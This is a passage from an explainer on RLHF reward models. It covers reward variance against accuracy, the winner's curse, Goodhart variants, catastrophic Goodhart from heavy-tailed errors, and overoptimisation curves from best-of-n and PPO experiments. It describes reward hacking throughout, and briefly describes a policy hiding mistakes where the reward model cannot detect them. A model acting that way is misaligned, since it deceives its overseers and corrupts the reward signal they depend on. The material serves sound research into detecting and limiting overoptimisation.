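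Suppose a policy answers the wine-stain question with the blotting advice about half the time and with the advice to wash as usual nearly all the rest of the time. Reward model A scores the two answers 1 and 0, and reward model B scores them 1 and 0.98. Both score nonsense −1, so their scores cover the same range and rank all three responses correctly. They are equally accurate, but the variance of the reward across the policy's answers is about 0.25 for A and 0.0001 for B.

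If p is the probability of the blotting answer, the expected reward rises with the log odds of that answer at a rate of

p(1 − p) × (difference between the two scores)

At the start this is 0.25 for A and 0.005 for B. With the same learning rate and no KL penalty, the policy takes fifty times as long to learn from B. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, even the best policy under B gives the blotting answer a probability of only 55%, while the best policy under A favours it by odds of about 22,000 to 1. Multiplying all of B's scores by 50 would help here but greatly exaggerate differences on prompts where B already separates the answers well. Best-of-n would work equally well with either model.

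Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time policy training needs to raise expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, however accurate the reward model is.

Two further theorems use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible response. One shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. Training is faster with the inaccurate model because it scores one response, which happens to be good, much higher than the others. The other theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, because the variance of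 a reward model's scores depends on which responses that policy tends to produce. The proofs assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

#### The experiments

The researchers used ArmoRM as the gold reward and a language model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs, some sampled from the policy and others from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the gold reward's scores without changing their order. They adjusted all the reward models to a common scale.

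| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with shrunken differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate model with shrunken differences raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes, one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on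 the gold reward itself did. With longer training, the proxies' advantage disappeared, and gold reward levelled off sooner or could fall.

These correlations come from six reward models, one of them built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The artificial model shows that low variance can slow learning. It is less clear how often ordinary reward models that are accurate on the policy's responses have this problem.

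High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it increased its own reward the most, but the gold reward didn't rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate. The reward model that raised the gold reward most varied with the policy.

### Held-out pairs come from before optimisation

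Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, which may be the starting policy or a set of other models. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses from a policy that keeps changing. Razin's table shows that the mismatch can exist before reinforcement learning starts. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was 76.2% accurate on responses from that dataset but 58.7% accurate on the policy's own. When policies were trained with reward models that had this pattern of accuracy, gold reward tended to fall.

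Optimisation widens the gap between the held-out responses and those the policy writes. If it moves the policy by a KL divergence of 10 nats, the policy's typical responses are about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable as they were at the start. A kind of answer that the starting policy wrote once in 22,000 attempts could become the usual answer. A held-out set of 3,000 pairs from the starting policy has only 6,000 responses, so it would probably not include a single example. Even excellent accuracy on this set could therefore give no information about how well the reward model scores the answers the policy ends up writing.

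Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare summaries from policies already trained on human feedback. Their reward models predicted the labellers' choices 62% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Part of the difficulty may be that summaries from an improved policy are more alike. The agreement between labellers and ROUGE, an older measure based on the words a summary shares with a reference, fell from about 57% on the supervised model's summaries to about 50% on those from the trained policies.

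Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on fresh responses from the current policy, but they need new labels whenever the policy changes substantially. A small set of these labels would still be more informative about the next stage of training than a large set of old ones.

### Better predictors than accuracy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tried to improve the accuracy measure by ignoring mistakes that are unlikely to affect training. Their measure doesn't count an error when a rejected response scores above the preferred one but below the policy's average score for that prompt, because training will generally still make the rejected response less likely.

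Some errors in a reward model can help training. Suppose a policy often writes a mediocre answer with a true reward of 0.8 and rarely writes an excellent one with a reward of 1. Training on the true reward first makes the mediocre answer more common, because it appears much more often, and the policy can keep writing it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score, the policy moves directly to the excellent one.

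The researchers trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even though they measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, replace the single accuracy figure with six scores. They keep the reward model fixed and train small classifiers on its last hidden state to predict properties such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. These scores correlated strongly with the quality of policies trained by PPO, and they also show gaps that are lost in an average. UltraRM, the gold reward in the PPO comparison from *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, scored 74.5%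 on helpfulness but only 54.5% on separating harmful from harmless responses. A Llama 2 chat model of the same size scored 78.1% on harmlessness without any reward training.

High accuracy on held-out pairs is good evidence that a reward model has learned the preferences in its data, and low accuracy is a good reason to reject it. Accuracy also predicts best-of-n results fairly well when the candidates resemble the test responses. But accuracy doesn't reliably show which of several decent reward models will train the best policy, or how far a policy can be optimised before its quality falls. To find out, developers have to train a policy against the reward model and check its responses with fresh human labels or an independent judge.

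## Why does optimisation seek out a reward model's errors?

Best-of-n keeps the response with the highest score. That response may score highest because it is good, because the reward model scores it too high, or both. So even if the errors average zero over all the candidates, they average above zero among the winners. In the extreme case, a policy writes 100 equally good answers about the wine stain, so their scores differ only by error and best-of-n picks the answer with the largest overestimate.

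Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The problem gets worse as the number of candidates, N, grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores as N grew. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of selection gradually. It makes high-scoring responses more probable, and overrated responses are over-represented among them.

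### Independent noise

The simplest model of a flawed score is S = X + Z, where X is a response's true value and Z is an error unrelated to it. Let both be normally distributed with mean zero. If a response scores s, the probability density of its true value x is proportional to

exp(−x² / 2Var(X)) · exp(−(s − x)² / 2Var(Z))

The first factor is larger for true values that are common, and the second for true values that require only a small error. Their product is a bell curve in x, so its mean is at its peak, where x/Var(X) = (s − x)/Var(Z). Solving for x gives

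E[X | S = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true values have variance 1 and the errors have variance 0.5, the fraction is two-thirds. A response that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 1.

With these variances, the best of 16 responses has an average score of 2.16 and an average true value of 1.44. For the best of 1,000, the average score is 3.97 and the average true value is 2.65. The overestimate grows from 0.72 to 1.32, but the true value also nearly doubles. Independent normal noise makes the chosen response worse than its score suggests, but it never makes true value fall, because the fraction in the formula is always positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the formula also holds approximately when the noise isn't normal but stays within a narrow range. In their experiments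 true value did eventually fall, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

The guarantee is relative to the average candidate. An existing system may be better than all the candidates, and then noise can lead developers to replace it with something worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by e, measured with noise that has standard deviation e. A rule that accepts any change with a positive measured gain would accept about 16% of such changes. Their measured gains would average about 0.5e, although each makes the system worse by e.

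The formula also assumes that the score is equally noisy for every response. Suppose one response scores 3 with an error variance of 2, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected true values are 1 and 1.6, so the higher-scoring response is worse in expectation. When reliability varies, selection by raw score favours the responses that the reward model scores least reliably.

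### How quality can fall

Recall that the ideal result of KL-penalised training is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where the sum Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this distribution π* and rewrite the penalised objective for any policy π:

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call π* an exponential tilt of the starting policy and use it as a simplified model of real training, which only approximates π*.

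Suppose the policy can give three answers about the wine stain. Answer A advises blotting and has a true value of 0.9. Answer B advises washing the shirt as usual and has a true value of 0.6. Answer C confidently recommends an unsuitable product and has a true value of 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0 respectively. It correctly ranks A above B but overrates C, which the starting policy rarely writes.

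| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.510 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.576 | 0.761 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.628 | 0.744 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.857 | 0.557 | 2.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.404 | 3.84 |

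As β falls from a high value, the proxy reward rises throughout. The average true value also rises at first, mainly because A replaces B, and peaks at about 0.762 near β = 0.35. Below that, the loss from C's growth outweighs the gain from A, and the average true value falls towards 0.4 as β approaches zero.

Held-out pairs would give little warning. If developers sampled pairs of different answers from the starting policy, about 92% would compare A with B. The reward model would order all of these correctly, so its pairwise accuracy would be about 92%.

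Best-of-n runs into the same error at a different rate. The highest-scoring of four answers has an average true value of 0.844, because B rarely wins and C is usually absent. With 100 answers, C appears in 87% of the batches and wins whenever it does, so the average falls to 0.466.

As 1/β increases, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and proxy reward under the current policy. In the example, this covariance is about 0.011 at the start and −0.004 at β = 0.3. The average true value therefore starts to fall when the covariance becomes negative among the responses the policy currently produces, regardless of its sign among the original responses.

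*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger: it can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline immediately. If C's true value were 1.0, for example, true reward would improve steadily.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects, which often occur together.

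Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse under independent noise. If a reward model's score depends partly on a quirk of phrasing unrelated to quality, the top-scoring responses have more of that quirk than the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for the expected overestimate. Developers need to know how large the errors are on the responses being scored to make that correction. If all scores are equally noisy, the correction shrinks them without changing which response wins.

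In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. This can happen because the learned relationship is too simple. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. It can also happen because conditions really change, such as when the wind is so strong that an instrument built for lighter winds reads too low.

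This can happen without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where an intermediate treatment level is best, but a model that is accurate and well calibrated on past data leads to choosing the highest level. The model predicts a result comparable to the best achievable, but the actual result is zero. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

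Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. In another example from Gao and colleagues, answers may be both long and good because they are informative. A reward model that has learned to reward length will favour padded answers that are no more informative than short ones. Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart and expect similar results.

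Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "causal Goodhart" more narrowly, for cases where someone intervenes in the process that produces the measure. On their definition, best-of-n can't cause it, because it only selects from answers the policy has already written. With best-of-n, a length bias would instead lead to regressional or extremal effects. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, so the same bias could also lead to causal Goodhart.

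Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. In a familiar example, which may be only a legend, British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. With a reward model, the equivalent would be a policy that actively manipulates its score, for instance by hiding mistakes where it predicts that the reward model won't detect them. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from their GPT-3-based models, but they warn that the trends they measured may not hold for policies capable of it.

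#### Which kind makes quality fall?

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. One reason is that gold reward would keep rising with proxy reward if regressional Goodhart were the only effect and the noise met the conditions of their formula. They also found that their fitted curves bent downward less for larger reward models, as one would expect if larger models extrapolate better.

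In these experiments, the simulated labeller always preferred the response with the higher gold reward, so random labelling mistakes can't explain the decline. The errors must have come from how the proxy models learned and generalised. But the experiments didn't isolate the four effects, and the decline could also have come from errors that were already related to quality among the starting policy's responses. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that extremal Goodhart was the main cause.

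### Rare but enormous errors

The frequency of very large errors can matter more than the average error size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, only a weak version of Goodhart's law holds. If large discrepancies follow a power law and are more common than equally large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

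Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what this means for training with a KL penalty. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions aren't.

Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the starting policy. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that gave such responses a total probability of 1% would raise its average proxy reward by at least about 10 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the starting policy. Responses with errors above a million would give the same gain at 0.0003 nats if their total probability rose to one in 100,000, and a gain of 1,000 points at 0.03 nats if it rose to one in 1,000. If the errors were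 instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, giving a total probability of 1% to responses with errors above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

In general, giving probability c/t to errors above t costs roughly

(c/t) · log(1 / P(error > t))

nats. With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t increases while the gain stays at about c. In terms of the tilted policy, the sum Z(x) is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

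If true value is light-tailed under the starting policy, then as a new policy's KL divergence from it approaches zero, the new policy's average true value must approach that of the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues conclude that some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward, arbitrarily small KL divergence and essentially no gain in true value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result requires the proxy reward to be heavy-tailed with a finite mean, but doesn't require the errors to be independent of true value.

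A contrasting result holds for light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. If true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, the policy's average true value grows without bound as β approaches zero.

These theorems show that catastrophic policies exist, not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to increase together, in which case true value could still rise. They are more concerned about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the easiest way for a policy to raise its proxy reward might then be to make its rare errors more extreme, at the expense of its other responses.

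#### Tails in real reward models

To check whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, a model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but compatible with light tails.

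Random samples rarely reach extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model. Doing so would raise average reward by only about 0.02.

This is reassuring about these two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The researchers also measured the tails of the whole score, not of its error. A light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. No reward model with a limited input length can be strictly heavy-tailed, because it has finitely many possible inputs and so a highest score. The practical question is whether the scores resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over the range a policy can reach.

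A bounded reward, such as one produced by the logistic transformation in the CRISP recipe, rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Ordinary over-optimisation can still happen, as it does in the wine-stain example, where all the scores lie between 0 and 1.

### Errors that depend on quality

If the errors in real reward models are light-tailed, the theorem about independent errors seems to imply that over-optimisation shouldn't happen. Kwa and colleagues suggest that Gao's team still measured a decline because the errors depend on true value. Responses with unusually large errors may have features that raise the score but that people dislike.

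Selecting for higher reward scores can lower the average true value of the selected responses even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores a response without error if its true value is outside the range from −1 to 1, and adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 if it is inside. If only responses scoring above a threshold are kept, raising that threshold from 1 to 3 lowers their average true value from 0.74 to 0.34. If the errors for all responses followed that same normal distribution, the average would rise from 0.49 to 0.81.

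The average falls because excellent responses are rare and scored accurately, whereas mediocre responses are common and sometimes scored far too high by chance. Above a high threshold, these overscored mediocre responses outnumber excellent ones. Checking that the reward model is unbiased at each level of quality would not detect this, because developers would also need to know how the spread of the errors varies with quality.

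### Errors outside the labelled data

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes RLHF as a decision problem whose objective is misspecified in a way that depends on the decision. Optimisation changes which responses are common, and this changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple version of the problem. Suppose a policy writes a bad response once in 1,000 attempts. The reward model correctly scores good responses 0, but it scores bad ones 1 when their true value is −1. Over the policy's original responses, the mean squared error is only 0.004, since 99.9% of the scores are right. Optimising with β = 0.1 raises the share of bad responses from 0.1% to about 96%.

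They also prove a bound on how much worse the optimised policy can be than the best policy for the true reward, measured by the KL-penalised objective. The bound is essentially the product of three quantities:

- 1/(2β), which represents the strength of optimisation;
- the variance of the reward model's error on the distribution that the labelled responses came from;
- the largest factor by which optimisation can make a response more probable than it was in that distribution.

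In the example, with labels drawn from the original policy, the last factor is about 957. It outweighs the small error variance, so the bound is too loose to be useful. The reward model here is wrong about only one kind of response, and optimisation multiplies the share of that kind.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such errors are to be expected because a reward model compresses many aspects of quality into one number, so very different responses can receive the same score. A sound proof and a fabricated one might score equally well, and the fabricated one may be easier for a policy to produce. The hypothesis offers a common explanation for many observed failures, but it doesn't predict how large the errors will be. Gans (2026) makes the related point in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that exponential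 tilting, which concentrates a model on one fixed reward, is useful when that reward matches what people want but can amplify the harm when it doesn't.

#### How much improvement can the labels support?

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* approaches the problem from the other direction and asks how much true improvement a given amount of preference data allows. Its theoretical model treats the true values of responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation s. For a dataset of M comparisons and a policy limited to a KL divergence of K nats, the expected gain over the starting policy is at most

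s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The minimum reflects two separate limits. A policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can't concentrate enough on the best responses to gain more than s√(2K), even if their values are known exactly. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and in the model the labels give no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than the highest value among the relevant responses that were compared.

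Suppose s = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000. The data then limit the gain to about 4.17, and a KL budget above 8.7 nats doesn't raise that limit. Doubling the comparisons raises it only to 4.33. The researchers conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a larger budget risks over-optimisation.

Their experiments support slow growth more clearly than they support this exact formula. For their smallest proxy models, with noise-free labels and best-of-n, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The theoretical model also gives every response an independent value, so it leaves out much of what makes reward models useful, which is that a neural network can learn from one response about similar ones.

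#### More capable optimisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument from written responses to agents rewarded for the outcomes of their actions in the world. In the paper's model, random behaviour is useless but harmless, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't bring about an extreme outcome. An agent that knows its environment well can bring one about, and if its reward is unrelated to what people want, the result is usually far worse than random behaviour.

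The researchers give conditions under which a highly capable agent does badly even when its reward contains some information about people's preferences. To avoid this, the designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about them. With the right limit on the agent's capability, the same imperfect reward leads to valuable outcomes, much as a moderate β does in the wine-stain example.

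The result depends on assuming that the great majority of possible outcomes are much worse than the present state, and that the agent finds the exact maximum of its reward. It therefore describes the limit of perfect optimisation and doesn't show how capable an agent has to be before further optimisation does harm. That point has to be measured for each reward model and policy.

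## How does true quality change as optimisation increases?

Stiennon and colleagues tested how stronger optimisation affected their summaries of Reddit posts. They used PPO to train several policies against an earlier version of their main reward model, each with a different KL coefficient. Human labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries written by the posts' authors.

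At first, policies further from the supervised model won more of these comparisons. Beyond a certain point they won fewer, although the reward model predicted they would win more. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats, so it was writing summaries the supervised model would almost never have produced.

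A fixed formula can also be over-optimised. When the researchers optimised for ROUGE, the older measure based on shared words, quality similarly rose and then fell. With best-of-n, quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under any of the learned reward models, and at a much lower level.

### Checking one reward model with another

Measuring curves like this requires many human comparisons at every level of optimisation to detect small differences in quality. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a test that needs fewer of them. The Anthropic researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimised policies against one, the train model, and also scored the responses with the other, the test model, which had no influence on the policies.

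They used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, policies of all seven sizes trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes scored every policy throughout training. The KL penalty hardly restrained the policies. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so it usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1.

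In every case, the train and test reward models' scores agreed early in training and later diverged, with the test model's score being lower. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model.

A gap between the two scores shows that the policy has improved less than the train model's score suggests, but not that its responses have become worse. The researchers also warn that the two models may fail in the same way. If labellers tended to favour long answers, both models would learn this bias, and their scores would agree even while the policy exploited it. The test can therefore reveal over-optimisation but can't rule it out.

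In these runs, the reward also rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, a pattern that later work built on. The researchers' explanation is that a small change to the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the divergence in proportion to the square of that size, because the divergence starts at its minimum of zero. Reward is then proportional to √KL while the policy stays fairly close to its starting point.

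### A reward model in place of the labellers

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, as the measure of true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses sampled from the policy, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

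All the models used the GPT-3 architecture, and the prompts were the varied instructions collected for InstructGPT. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to have a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 0.5 means an improvement of half a standard deviation. Except in one experiment on the KL penalty, they set that penalty to zero, so only PPO's own limit on each update kept the policy near its starting point.

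For best-of-n, they went up to n = 60,000. They didn't need new samples for every smaller n. Suppose the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the proxy ranks them from lowest to highest. The response in position i is the best of a randomly chosen group of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's gold reward by this probability gives the average result of best-of-n over all possible groups, with much less random variation than drawing a few groups would.

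One of the paper's examples shows what the 12-million-parameter proxy selected on a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses drawn | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
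| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

For one prompt, the response with the highest proxy score out of ten was correct, but the top response out of a hundred was wrong and scored much higher. Gold reward moves erratically on a single prompt, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

### Two formulas and their peaks

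Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward R closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to each experiment, with different values for the two methods. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the gain wear off sooner.

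The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward is highest at

d = α / (2β)

where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to the starting policy's level at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak gold reward of β exp(α/β − 1). The reward returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. Gold reward therefore falls more gradually under reinforcement learning, relative to the distance already covered.

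The following figures are purely illustrative. They use α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.36 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| 54.6 | – | 0.89 (peak) |
| 100 | – | 0.84 |
| 403 | – | 0.00 |

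In this example, best-of-n works best with about 147 responses per prompt. With about 22,000, it loses a quarter of the gain, and it would lose all of it with about 24 million. In practice, best-of-n therefore covers only the early part of the range that reinforcement learning can reach.

Some later texts misstate the formula for reinforcement learning. For example, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the quadratic form, which applies to best-of-n. The difference matters for predictions far from the starting point. If a curve peaks at 54.6 nats, gold reward returns to zero at about 218 nats under the quadratic form, but at 403 nats under the correct logarithmic form.

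#### How well the formulas predict

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then accurately predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their test for reinforcement learning was weaker because they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and compared it with the rest.

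The formula for reinforcement learning also can't be right near the starting point, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix this, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d required an extra constant, and the best fits used small powers, which behave much like a logarithm. The formula was therefore chosen by trial and error to fit the data, rather than derived from a theory of how reward models fail.

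The proxy reward was harder to describe. It appeared to grow roughly in proportion to d, as in the Anthropic experiments, but a straight line fit poorly and none of the formulas predicted it reliably at higher divergences. Developers see only the proxy reward during training, so without a reliable formula for it they are less able to infer from its shape when gold reward has peaked.

#### Comparing the two methods

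Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach peak true quality and to pass it. With best-of-n, the divergence grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy left by the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to reward. For instance, a policy could change its phrasing and end up far from the initial policy without affecting either score.

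A policy trained to 10 nats has therefore not necessarily been optimised as hard as a best-of-n system at 10 nats. The methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward, but it then reached a higher peak gold reward.

### The effects of size and data

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Larger proxies gave higher peaks in true quality. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, and β fell as the proxies grew.

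The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest fall in β changes it substantially. In the illustrative example, lowering β from 0.12 to 0.10 moves the peak from 55 to 181 nats and raises its height from 0.89 to 1.35. A better reward model therefore allows a larger gain from training and much more optimisation before quality declines.

More data also led to higher gold reward and less over-optimisation, but α and β followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely improved on chance. The researchers tested whether the small datasets provided too few training steps. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686 (guessing gives 0.693). Four passes reduced it only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Repeating the data also left gold reward unchanged, so the proxies needed new comparisons,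 not just more training.

Larger proxies didn't need noticeably less data to pass this threshold, although the researchers mention that other internal results contradicted this. The threshold probably depends on the setup. Pretrained models have improved since GPT-3, and, as described earlier, heads on frozen features have learned something from 800 pairs.

The researchers also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Gold rewards at n = 1,000 weakly supported this, though the benchmark studies described earlier suggest that it doesn't extend to reinforcement learning.

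The researchers also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimising both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. This is surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were small by current standards.

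### What the gold model leaves out

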